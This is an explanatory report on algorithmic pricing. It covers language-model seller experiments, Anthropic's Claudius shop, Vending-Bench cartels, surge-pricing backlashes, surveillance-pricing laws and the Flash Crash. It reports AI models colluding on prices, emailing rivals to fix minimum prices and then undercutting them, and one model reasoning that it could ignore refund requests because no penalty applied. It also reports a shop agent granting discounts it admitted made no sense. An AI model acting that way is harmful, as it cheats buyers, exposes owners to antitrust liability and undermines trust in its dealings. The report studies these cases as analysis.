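| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient, but one cannot see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

Differences between sellers in goals, information or type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The seller with the larger model settled on a high price early, and the seller with the smaller model gradually moved towards it.

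Keppo and colleagues also conclude that high prices break down as the number of sellers grows. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they measured these against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers enter, and the same demand formula gives 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above those benchmarks. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but they still did not compete fully. Three sellers charged 2.00 on average, which is the monopoly price for three, but a language model might also pick 2.00 because it is a round number.

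A smaller set of tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave more extreme results. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and each would earn only about 24 at that price. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the average price to 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, and buyers did pay less, but each seller would earn about 33 if both charged 2.00. The difference in patience would therefore have lowered a price that was too high to maximize profit and brought the sellers' earnings closer to a cartel's.

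*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) kept the instruction and the information the same and varied the model. Four sellers used the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. Lee measured the profit gain as Calvano and colleagues did. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

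| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, not because the sellers competed hard. They earned less than they would have under competition. Gemini sometimes priced too high as well. It opened at 3.00 in every run, and in four of its 20 runs without other models, the price stayed there. In those four runs, each seller earned less than half the Nash profit, while the notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

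Gemini's high opening price tended to raise prices across the market, but other sellers gained most from it. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging six cents less, the DeepSeek sellers achieved a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for the Gemini sellers. Gemini rarely responded to being undercut once prices had settled.

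Lee found no significant difference, on average, between mixed markets and markets with a single model. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers differed in their objectives, their information, or whether they used a language model at all. Lee varied none of these, so the findings do not necessarily conflict. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the size of the model, prices barely moved. Lee's results for particular combinations are less certain, because most are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures at once.

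### What the model can see

The information a seller gives the model can matter as much as the instruction. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model in a more competitive market. Two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale, so the Nash price is close to cost.

In one setup, the model chose a price every period after reading the full record of both sellers' prices. In the other, it read a summary of how its own prices had performed and assigned a probability to each possible price. The software then used those probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 periods. Prices stayed high with the full record and fell almost to cost with the summary.

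The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers also changed one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices most. When the models saw full records and the rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 6% or less when they saw only a summary of their own results. Each variation had only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

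This helps explain why the other studies so often found high prices, since most of their sellers could see what the rival had charged. It also agrees with Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices fall when one seller loses that information. A company that asks the model for prices less often to save money, and sends it only a summary, might therefore unintentionally end up with more competitive prices.

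Sellers have a reason to use these models even where prices stay low. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, the model with summaries earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. A model with the full record could also get a rival that followed a simple rule to raise its price. In one run, the rival raised its price by one step after each sale and lowered it after each period without one. The model matched the rival's price from the third period, so both kept making sales, and by period 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. The model did worse against an algorithm that learned from the model's prices. That algorithm priced just below the model and took 71% of the combined profit.

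### Attempts to bring prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added this instruction for two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is barely above cost. At that price, each seller would earn about 2, compared with 22.3 under ordinary competition. Competition law does not require sellers to give up nearly all their profit, so most owners would reject this result too. The instruction may not be the only cause of the low price, because GPT-5-mini charged almost the same price when the researchers told it to consider only current profit and did not mention collusion.

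Garra's milder warning told DeepSeek-V3.1 only that someone was monitoring the market. With the profit wording, the warning lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, still above the Nash price of 1.47. The difference between the warnings may explain why the two studies disagree about how well such instructions work, but the studies also used different models.

Garra tested two other remedies, with seven runs for each wording. One deducted a penalty from a seller's profit when prices stayed above the Nash price. The model was given only the lower profit, with no mention of the penalty, but the average price fell to 1.51. A real regulator would find this hard to copy because the Nash price is rarely known outside a simulation. The other remedy added a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47. The two models then charged 1.33 on average, below the new Nash price of 1.38, though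 any extra competitor would have caused some of that fall.

### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's shop in its San Francisco office sold real goods for real money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system, and staff called it Claudius. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop.

Claudius lost money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also missed an easy profit when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

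One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The shop's records now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic considers these required checks among the most effective changes, but customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have helped the shop even without the changes.

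Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which was another copy of the same model. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. If an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, a 25% discount still leaves a profit of $1.50, while a full refund without a return loses $6. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects it was a poor check on Claudius because both were the same model.

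Andon Labs has since tested other agents in physical businesses. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, one called Mona brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure. An instruction to make a profit does not specify whether such a loss counts as a mistake or an investment.

### Price agreements in a simulated business

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, where the customers, suppliers and money are all simulated. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, so they can make explicit agreements, which the sellers in the market experiments could not.

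Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 in the single-player version and formed a price cartel in the Arena. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models but also performed worse. The tendency returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

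A July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models emailed each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers, much like the coffee seller who cut its price from 50 to 49.

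Sol finished with a balance of about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 had averaged about $11,182 when it ran a machine without competitors. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty. Sol still won, so refusing refunds was not necessary for a high score.

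*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* also describes price agreements, in simulated auctions where models from every major developer had an optional chat channel. Their instructions mentioned only profit, but the models repeatedly used the channel to set minimum prices.

### Instruction or judgement?

The three-question test is harder to apply to a language model because two parties shape its goals. The developer trains its general behaviour and the seller writes an instruction for a particular job, so a model can behave as it was trained to and still not do what the seller wants.

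Claudius priced tungsten cubes too low mostly because of poor judgement. Its instruction to make a profit was clear enough, and it could have looked up the cost before quoting a price. Losses became rare once the software displayed costs and the instructions required research, which fits this explanation.

The discounts are different because Claudius had the information it needed. It agreed that they made little sense, then went back to offering them. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. If so, this resembles the cases Shah and colleagues describe, in which a goal that works well in training leads to bad results elsewhere. Pleasing the person in the conversation is usually right for an assistant but expensive for a shopkeeper. Better instructions reduced the problem by compensating for a tendency that the original instruction had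 not created.

Whether the objective was misspecified in the Vending-Bench cartels depends on who counts as the owner. Andon Labs asked for the largest possible bank balance, and no simulated authority punishes price fixing. A real shop owner could be prosecuted for it, as the poster seller David Topkins was, and would probably reject the agreement. By that owner's standard, the instruction was misspecified because it left out the law, though the owner might say that a human employee would not need to be told. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 behaved differently on the same task, which suggests that training also affects the behavior.

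When models reach high prices without communicating, the instruction and the model's judgement may both be sound from the seller's point of view. The seller asked for long-run profit and got more of it, at the buyers' expense. The exceptions are the runs in which models set prices above the monopoly price, where a more accurate estimate of demand would have helped both sellers and buyers.

Some sellers would not want high prices that come from collusion, but they may have trouble finding out whether their model is colluding. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller into collusion. The answer was no, although the GPT-4 sellers in their experiment had charged well above the competitive price. They also quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

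## Customer backlash against dynamic and personalised prices

A customer who thinks a price is unfair may pay it once and then shop elsewhere. Pricing software usually records the sale but not the sales lost later, so an objective such as this week's profit can leave out a cost to the seller. Public backlash is one sign of that cost, but a rough one, because people also get angry about prices that no algorithm set.

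### What customers consider fair

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) describes telephone surveys of people in Toronto and Vancouver. In one of many similar questions, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked this question, 82% called the increase unfair.

| What the seller does | Respondents who called it unfair |
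|---|---|
| Raises the price of snow shovels after a storm | 82% |
| Passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 21% |
| Adds $40 to a tenant's rent because the tenant has taken a job nearby | 91% |
| Charges $200 above list price for a scarce car | 71% |
| Ends a $200 discount on a scarce car | 42% |
| Auctions the last popular doll before Christmas | 74% |
| Holds the same auction and gives the money to UNICEF | 21% |

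Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to a reference price, usually the last one they paid or saw, and accept that the seller is entitled to its usual profit. A seller may therefore raise prices to cover higher costs, but not to increase its profit by exploiting a customer's need. The rent question, the closest to personalised pricing, drew the strongest objection in the table.

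In the same surveys, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. These were answers given by telephone, so they may overstate how many people would actually switch. Kahneman and colleagues also point out that terms that seem unfair at first can come to seem normal over time, which may be why few travellers now complain that another passenger paid less for the same flight.

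Losing even a few customers can cancel the profit from a higher price. Suppose the hardware store sells 40 shovels after the storm. Charging $20 instead of $15 earns it an extra $200. If the store makes $50 a year from each buyer's other shopping, losing four of those buyers for a year costs it the same amount. Software that maximises the day's profit would still charge $20 and record the result as a success, because the loss comes later.

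If more than four buyers leave, the owner would reject that result, so the objective was misspecified. If the owner had asked for long-run profit and the software had assumed that customers never leave, the same $20 would be a model error. This error is hard to find because the loss appears months later, in sales of paint and light bulbs.

### Uber during the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, Uber's fares rose to four times their earlier level, according to CNN Money (2014). Bajekal reported in Time that the minimum fare was A$100 per ride. Uber told customers "Demand is off the charts!", according to the broadcaster KQED.

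Uber first defended the fares by announcing that it had raised them to bring more drivers into the area, as The Week's *Uber briefly quadruples prices for rides out of hostage-crisis Sydney* reports. Within an hour of that announcement it had backed down, according to The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work and how ethical is it*. It made rides out of the centre free and offered refunds, which CNN Money put at up to A$200. Eight days later, Uber published a fuller account, Curran's *An Apology* (2014), which explained that surge pricing had started automatically and that failing to stop it immediately was "the wrong decision".

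The software did what Uber had built it to do and correctly detected that there were more requests than cars, but Uber still rejected the result. This suggests that the objective was misspecified, although the first announcement shows that at least some staff approved of the fares until customers objected.

There is better evidence that Uber would have rejected the Sydney fares in advance. Its prices had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies. The cap was the fourth-highest fare multiplier of the previous 60 days, counting only the highest from each day. If the top four were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8. Uber extended the policy to the rest of the United States and promised to give its own share of emergency fares to the Red Cross, but it had no such cap in effect in Sydney.

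After the siege, Uber promised to standardise its disaster policy worldwide. When a blizzard approached New York in January 2015, Uber capped fares there at 2.8 times the normal rate. A cap like this depends on someone declaring an emergency, because the software registers many requests and few cars, just as it would after a football match.

### Does the defence of surge pricing hold in an emergency?

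Economists have a good case for surge pricing on ordinary busy nights. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) presents that case using Uber's data; Hall and Kendrick worked for the company. It examines the period after a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in New York, when up to four times the usual number of people opened the app and the fare peaked at 1.8 times the normal rate. The number of drivers nearby roughly doubled, some people decided not to request a ride, and nearly everyone who requested one got it.

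They compared this with New Year's Eve, when a technical fault switched surge pricing off across New York for 26 minutes. Fares fell to normal at one of the busiest times of the year. Waiting times rose sharply, and fewer than a quarter of requests ended in a ride. The two nights differed in other ways, but the fault was accidental, so the collapse is fairly strong evidence that the higher fares had been keeping the service going.

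Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl explain in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017) how low fares can sharply reduce the number of completed rides. When extra demand leaves few cars free, the app sends drivers to passengers who are far away, and drivers cannot carry anyone else on the way. Suppose there are 100 drivers and each ride takes 15 minutes. If each pickup takes five minutes, a driver completes three rides an hour, for a total of 300. If each pickup takes 15 minutes, the total falls by a third, to 200.

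Castillo later used Uber's data from Houston to estimate who gains from surge pricing, compared with a single fare at all times. Riders gained the equivalent of about 3.6% of gross revenue, while drivers lost about 1% and Uber about 0.5%. Riders gain because a single fare would have to be high all day to prevent shortages at the busiest times.

The argument about distant pickups also applies in an emergency, perhaps more strongly, but the argument about attracting drivers is weaker. Higher pay may not draw many drivers to streets that the police have closed, and a company might not want them there. Uber does not seem to have published figures on how many drivers came to central Sydney.

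The fare also affects who goes without a ride. After a concert, a fan who refuses to pay 1.8 times the usual fare can wait in a bar for half an hour. During a siege, a fare of A$100 deters people who cannot afford it, who are not necessarily those in least danger. Willingness to pay is a tolerable proxy for how much people need a ride on a normal night, but a poor one when everybody needs to leave.

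A surge fare both attracts drivers and limits requests for rides. Uber eventually separated these functions by making rides free for passengers while still paying drivers the higher rates. If a normal fare was A$25 and drivers kept 80%, a fourfold rate would cost Uber A$80 a ride, or A$80,000 for 1,000 rides. A company can afford that for a day, but it still has to decide who gets a car, and free rides attract even more requests than normal fares do. A modest cap on passenger fares, with the company paying drivers the difference, would probably handle a shortage better.

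The doll auction suggests that such a scheme would also cause less anger, because respondents objected much less when the seller did not keep the money. Uber's promise to the Red Cross followed the same logic.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, charged different customers different prices for the same item in the same shop at the same time. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups documented this in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, volunteers in four cities filled identical baskets of 18 to 20 items from the same Safeway or Target shop and took screenshots of the prices. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in usable data.

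About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Differences on single items partly cancelled out, so the total for a whole basket varied by about 7%.

From this, the researchers calculated a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a household of four, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends. The $1,200 is more an upper limit than an estimate, because a household would pay that much more than its neighbour only if it were in the most expensive group all year and the neighbour were in the cheapest.

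It is also unclear whether the tests raised prices on average. Instacart told the researchers that most customers saw the standard price. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw $4.89 for a box of crackers and the rest saw less. If Instacart was right, $4.89 was the standard price and the other shoppers were offered discounts. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest basket totals, and the others would have paid more.

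Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data. The study's results are consistent with this. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for some shops, past use of Instacart, and found no statistically meaningful differences. They could have missed a small effect, because the study had 193 people spread over five tests.

Instacart had bought the software, Eversight, in 2022 and offered the tests to retailers from 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It advertised that Eversight could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3%, and told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". This was a selling point, but it also weakened the tests. Customers who do not know that others pay less cannot resent it, so the tests would measure how many boxes of crackers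 sold at each price but not how many customers would leave if they found out.

Customers found out about the price tests in December 2025, when the study came out. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that, in a survey accompanying the study, 72% of people who had used Instacart in the past year did not want such pricing for any reason. On 22 December, less than two weeks after the study's release, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform, though retailers can still charge different prices in different shops. Instacart wrote that the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations, but insisted that they had never used personal data or responded to demand.

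Instacart's decision is good evidence that the tests left out something it cared about, either its customers' reaction or the government's. The FTC had reportedly demanded information about its pricing software by then, so the company may have been trying to avoid trouble with regulators rather than responding to a loss of customers. It has not published figures on lost customers.

Random price changes are the most reliable way to measure how buyers respond to prices, and ending the tests also gives that up. Instacart's partners can still compare shops that charge different prices, which customers seem to mind less, but those shops differ in ways other than price.

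### Wendy's and Oasis

Wendy's, an American burger chain, faced a similar backlash without charging anyone a different price. In February 2024 its chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that the company would spend about $20 million on digital menu boards and could begin testing "dynamic pricing" in 2025. News reports compared the plan to Uber's surge pricing, customers threatened a boycott, and Burger King offered free burgers to mock its rival. Wendy's replied that the press had misread the plan, that it had never intended to raise prices at busy times, and that the boards might let it offer discounts at quiet times.

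Nobody outside the company can check what it would have done. Either way, customers were reacting to two words on a conference call, and there was no algorithm whose objective could have been wrong. The two versions of the plan may not have differed much. A burger that costs $6 at lunch and $5 at three o'clock can be described as a $5 burger with a lunchtime surcharge or a $6 burger with an afternoon discount, and people judge the surcharge more harshly, as with the scarce car.

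Oasis fans paid higher prices when tickets for the band's reunion concerts went on sale in Britain and Ireland on 31 August 2024. Some queued online for hours and then found standing tickets at about £355 instead of about £150. Fans and politicians blamed dynamic pricing. The band said it had not known dynamic pricing would be used, and later announced that its North American concerts would not use it.

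The CMA investigated Ticketmaster, which had sold the tickets, and reported in March 2025 that it had found no evidence of an algorithm adjusting prices in real time. Ticketmaster had released some standing tickets at a lower price, then released the rest at a much higher price once those had sold out. It had also labelled some seats "platinum" and sold them for nearly two and a half times the standard price, without making clear that they were no better than ordinary seats in the same part of the stadium.

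The CMA was concerned that fans had not known what they would pay or what they were getting. In September 2025 Ticketmaster agreed to announce tiered prices 24 hours before a sale, give people in the queue more price information, and stop using misleading labels. None of these changes involves a pricing algorithm.

The fans had reason to be angry, since many had queued for hours expecting a price that was no longer on offer, but they were wrong about the cause. The organisers lost few sales over it, because the concerts sold out. A backlash shows that an algorithm's objective was wrong only if there is also evidence that the algorithm set the price and that its owner would have given up some income to avoid the reaction. Uber's and Instacart's responses to their customers' complaints provide at least partial evidence of both.

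### Laws on personalised prices

American lawmakers have responded mainly to the use of personal data to set prices, which they call surveillance pricing. New York State acted first, with a disclosure law that took effect in November 2025. A seller whose algorithm sets a price from a customer's personal data must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Each violation can cost the seller up to $1,000, according to *Weighing the Cost* by Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues. Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice does not show customers which data the seller used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

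Bans followed in 2026:

| Place | What it prohibits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Using personal data to charge more for untaxed food, in large food shops and grocery delivery | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| New Jersey | Using personal data to charge shoppers different prices for the same groceries | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
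| New York City | Surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |

New York City voted 44 to 5 to bar surveillance pricing, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). The state legislature passed a similar bill in June, and it was awaiting the governor's decision in July. Connecticut has also passed a law, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* (2026).

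The bans differ most in whether shoppers can enforce them. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the ban, and it must first give the company 45 days to correct the violation (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026). New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

These laws would not have stopped most of the prices that caused the backlashes. Maryland's law uses "dynamic pricing" to mean prices based on a person's data, so it would not cover a random test like Instacart's, if Instacart described it correctly. It also allows a shop to raise everyone's price when supplies run short. The original bill would have required retailers to hold each price for a full business day, but legislators removed that rule, according to Mondaq's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law*.

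The exemptions for discounts leave a larger gap. Suppose a shop wants to charge $6 for a box of cereal to customers who would pay it and $5 to everyone else. Maryland forbids it from setting the price at $5 and adding $1 for the first group, but allows it to set the price at $6 and send the second group a $1 loyalty coupon, even though each customer pays the same under both plans. The law closely follows the public's sense of fairness, including the view that losing a discount is fairer than paying a surcharge.

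Retailers rely on the same distinction. The National Retail Federation, an American trade association, argues in *Debunking 5 myths around algorithmic pricing* (2026) that shops use digital pricing overwhelmingly to offer discounts, and that a shop with unfair prices would lose customers to competitors. NJBIA, a business association that opposed New Jersey's law, warned that the law could end some coupons and loyalty schemes, although it has exceptions for discounts that shops offer openly.

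Whether discounts help customers depends on the list price. If a shop that would otherwise have charged everyone $5.50 instead charges $6, or $5 with a coupon, customers with coupons save 50 cents and the others pay 50 cents more. A ban on such coupons might reverse both effects, much as home insurance prices for new customers rose in Britain after the ban on charging loyal customers more. Measuring these effects requires data on both list prices and discounts, which few researchers have.

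The FTC may soon have such data. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta, Walmart and Target, to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. James reports that each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond. The orders are requests for information, not accusations, and the FTC has not said when it will publish what it learns.

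### Electronic shelf labels

New Jersey's law also restricts electronic shelf labels, the small screens that replace paper price tags. Shops may not connect them to surveillance pricing software, and they may not install new ones for a year from 1 February 2027, while a state agency studies the technology. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) notes that existing labels can stay. Critics fear that shops will use the screens to raise prices at busy times. The NRF replies that retailers mainly use them to make scheduled price changes more accurately and to keep shelf and till prices the same.

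The best available evidence so far supports the retailers. In 2025 the economists Ioannis Stamatopoulos, Robert Sanders and Robert Bray compared prices at an American grocery chain with more than 100 shops before and after it installed the labels, using data from 2019 to 2024. They looked for the short-lived price increases that a surge would produce. Such increases affected about 0.005% of products on a given day before the change, and the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points afterwards. In a shop with 50,000 products, that is two or three items a day before the labels and less than one extra item every three days afterwards. Discounts became slightly more common.

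Other chains may not show the same restraint, and a chain that planned to raise prices at busy times might not have shared its data. Still, the finding is what we would expect from the snow-shovel survey, because a grocer sees the same customers every week and has a lot to lose by annoying them. Shelf labels are also poorly suited to personalised pricing, since everyone in the aisle can read them. None of the shops in the main Instacart tests had electronic labels, and the different prices appeared on customers' own phones, where nobody else could see them.

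## How long people take to notice and correct bad prices

A bad price does little damage if someone corrects it quickly. Oversight lag is the time from the first harmful price to its correction. It consists of the time it takes for someone to notice the price (detection time), for someone with authority to work out the cause and choose a response (decision time), and for the right prices to be restored (repair time).

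It took about two days to detect the Informed Repricer bug of April 2018, four to decide what to do about it and one to repair it, so a faster repair could have saved at most one of the seven days.

### What a shorter lag saves

Suppose an employee sets a price £5 too low on a product that sells ten units an hour. The error is steady, so the loss is

orders per hour × loss per order × hours.

A lag of 24 hours costs 10 × £5 × 24, or £1,200. Halving the lag saves half of that, £600.

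Halving the time taken to correct a bad price saves a larger share of the loss when the error is growing than when it is constant. Suppose two repricers undercut each other, cutting the price of a £20 item by 5% every hour. The price is £19 in the first hour, £10.81 in the twelfth and £5.84 in the twenty-fourth. If the shop still sells ten units an hour, it loses about £2,110 in revenue over 24 hours but only £653 over the first 12, so halving the time saves 69% of the loss. The true saving would probably be larger, because orders would increase as the price fell.

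The effect of compounding is even clearer when prices rise. Increasing by 26.8% a day, the price of *The Making of a Fly* would have taken about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to its peak of $23.7 million. Halfway through, the book would have cost about $56,600, or 0.2% of the peak. The high price did the booksellers little harm, since overcharging loses a seller only the profit on missed sales, while undercharging can lose them the goods as well.

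### Who noticed first

In the cases described earlier, people took anywhere from hours to years to notice and correct bad prices. Most of these times are estimates, because the companies rarely published when the first bad price appeared.

| Case | Time to correction | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| *The Making of a Fly* | About seven weeks, if the price started near $135 | A customer |
| RepricerExpress | About an hour to stop the wrong prices, then several hours to restore the old ones | Shoppers |
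| Zillow Offers | Probably three to four months | The owner, as far as the public record shows |
| Uber in Sydney | Less than a day | Customers |
| RealPage | About seven years, if the allegations are right | Journalists and renters |

The Zillow figure runs from July 2021, the start of the quarter in which the company bought the most homes, to 18 October, when it stopped signing new contracts. The RealPage figure runs from October 2018, the start of the period covered by the renters' settlements, to the federal settlement of November 2025. RealPage would dispute that anything needed correcting.

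An absurd price, such as $2 million for a book about fruit flies, is easy to spot even without knowing the market. A price that is 3% too high looks like any other price, and the seller may need months of sales figures to detect the error. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 2%. A price 3% too high then reduces sales by six units a week, which is well within the usual variation. The shop would need about 12 weeks of data before the average fell clearly outside the range expected by chance.

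Customers who notice a bad price also have little reason to report it. Shoppers who find a phone for a penny order several, and if a price is slightly high, they pay it or buy elsewhere. One seller hit by the RepricerExpress failure learned of it when a competitor called him.

People take longest to notice and correct bad prices when the error makes money for the person monitoring them. A landlord whose revenue is rising has little reason to investigate the software, and a tenant who pays $25 a month too much cannot see what the rent would otherwise have been. Zillow lost money by overpaying for homes, but most of the loss would appear only when it resold them months later.

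### The crash of 6 May 2010

Some errors grow too quickly for any person to stop them. Financial exchanges have more experience of this than shops do, and the best-known example is the US "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

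At 2.32pm in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund had set its software to target sales equal to 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

Trading volume was presumably a proxy for how much the market could absorb, since a large sale usually moves the price less in a busy market. But volume also rose as the price collapsed, so the rule raised the software's selling target as buyers withdrew. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, however far the price had fallen.

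The software sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Traders who buy and resell within the day normally absorb part of a sale like this, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 28 seconds after 2.45pm, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The index future then fell 12.75 points, just over 1%, in about half a second.

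At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level, so each sale in a chain can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarts trading with an auction like the one that opens each day. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. By 3.08pm it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

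Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2.40pm and 3pm, investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% above or below their 2.40pm levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for close to $100,000.

These extreme prices came from stub quotes, which the SEC (2010) defines as offers so far from the market price that the firm making them does not expect anyone to accept them. Exchanges required market makers, the firms that stand ready to trade a share, to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could satisfy the rule by offering to buy at a penny and sell at $100,000. When the other orders ran out, automated systems matched customers' orders with these stub quotes.

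The stub quotes are a second example of a proxy in the same crash. The exchanges wanted someone to be willing to trade at a sensible price, but their rule required only a price to buy and a price to sell. The fund's rule left out price altogether, and neither result required a bug.

It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed, so the end of its selling cannot explain the recovery. Individual shares had no common pause, and some kept falling, which also suggests that the pause helped. But this is a single case, and buyers might have returned within seconds without the pause.

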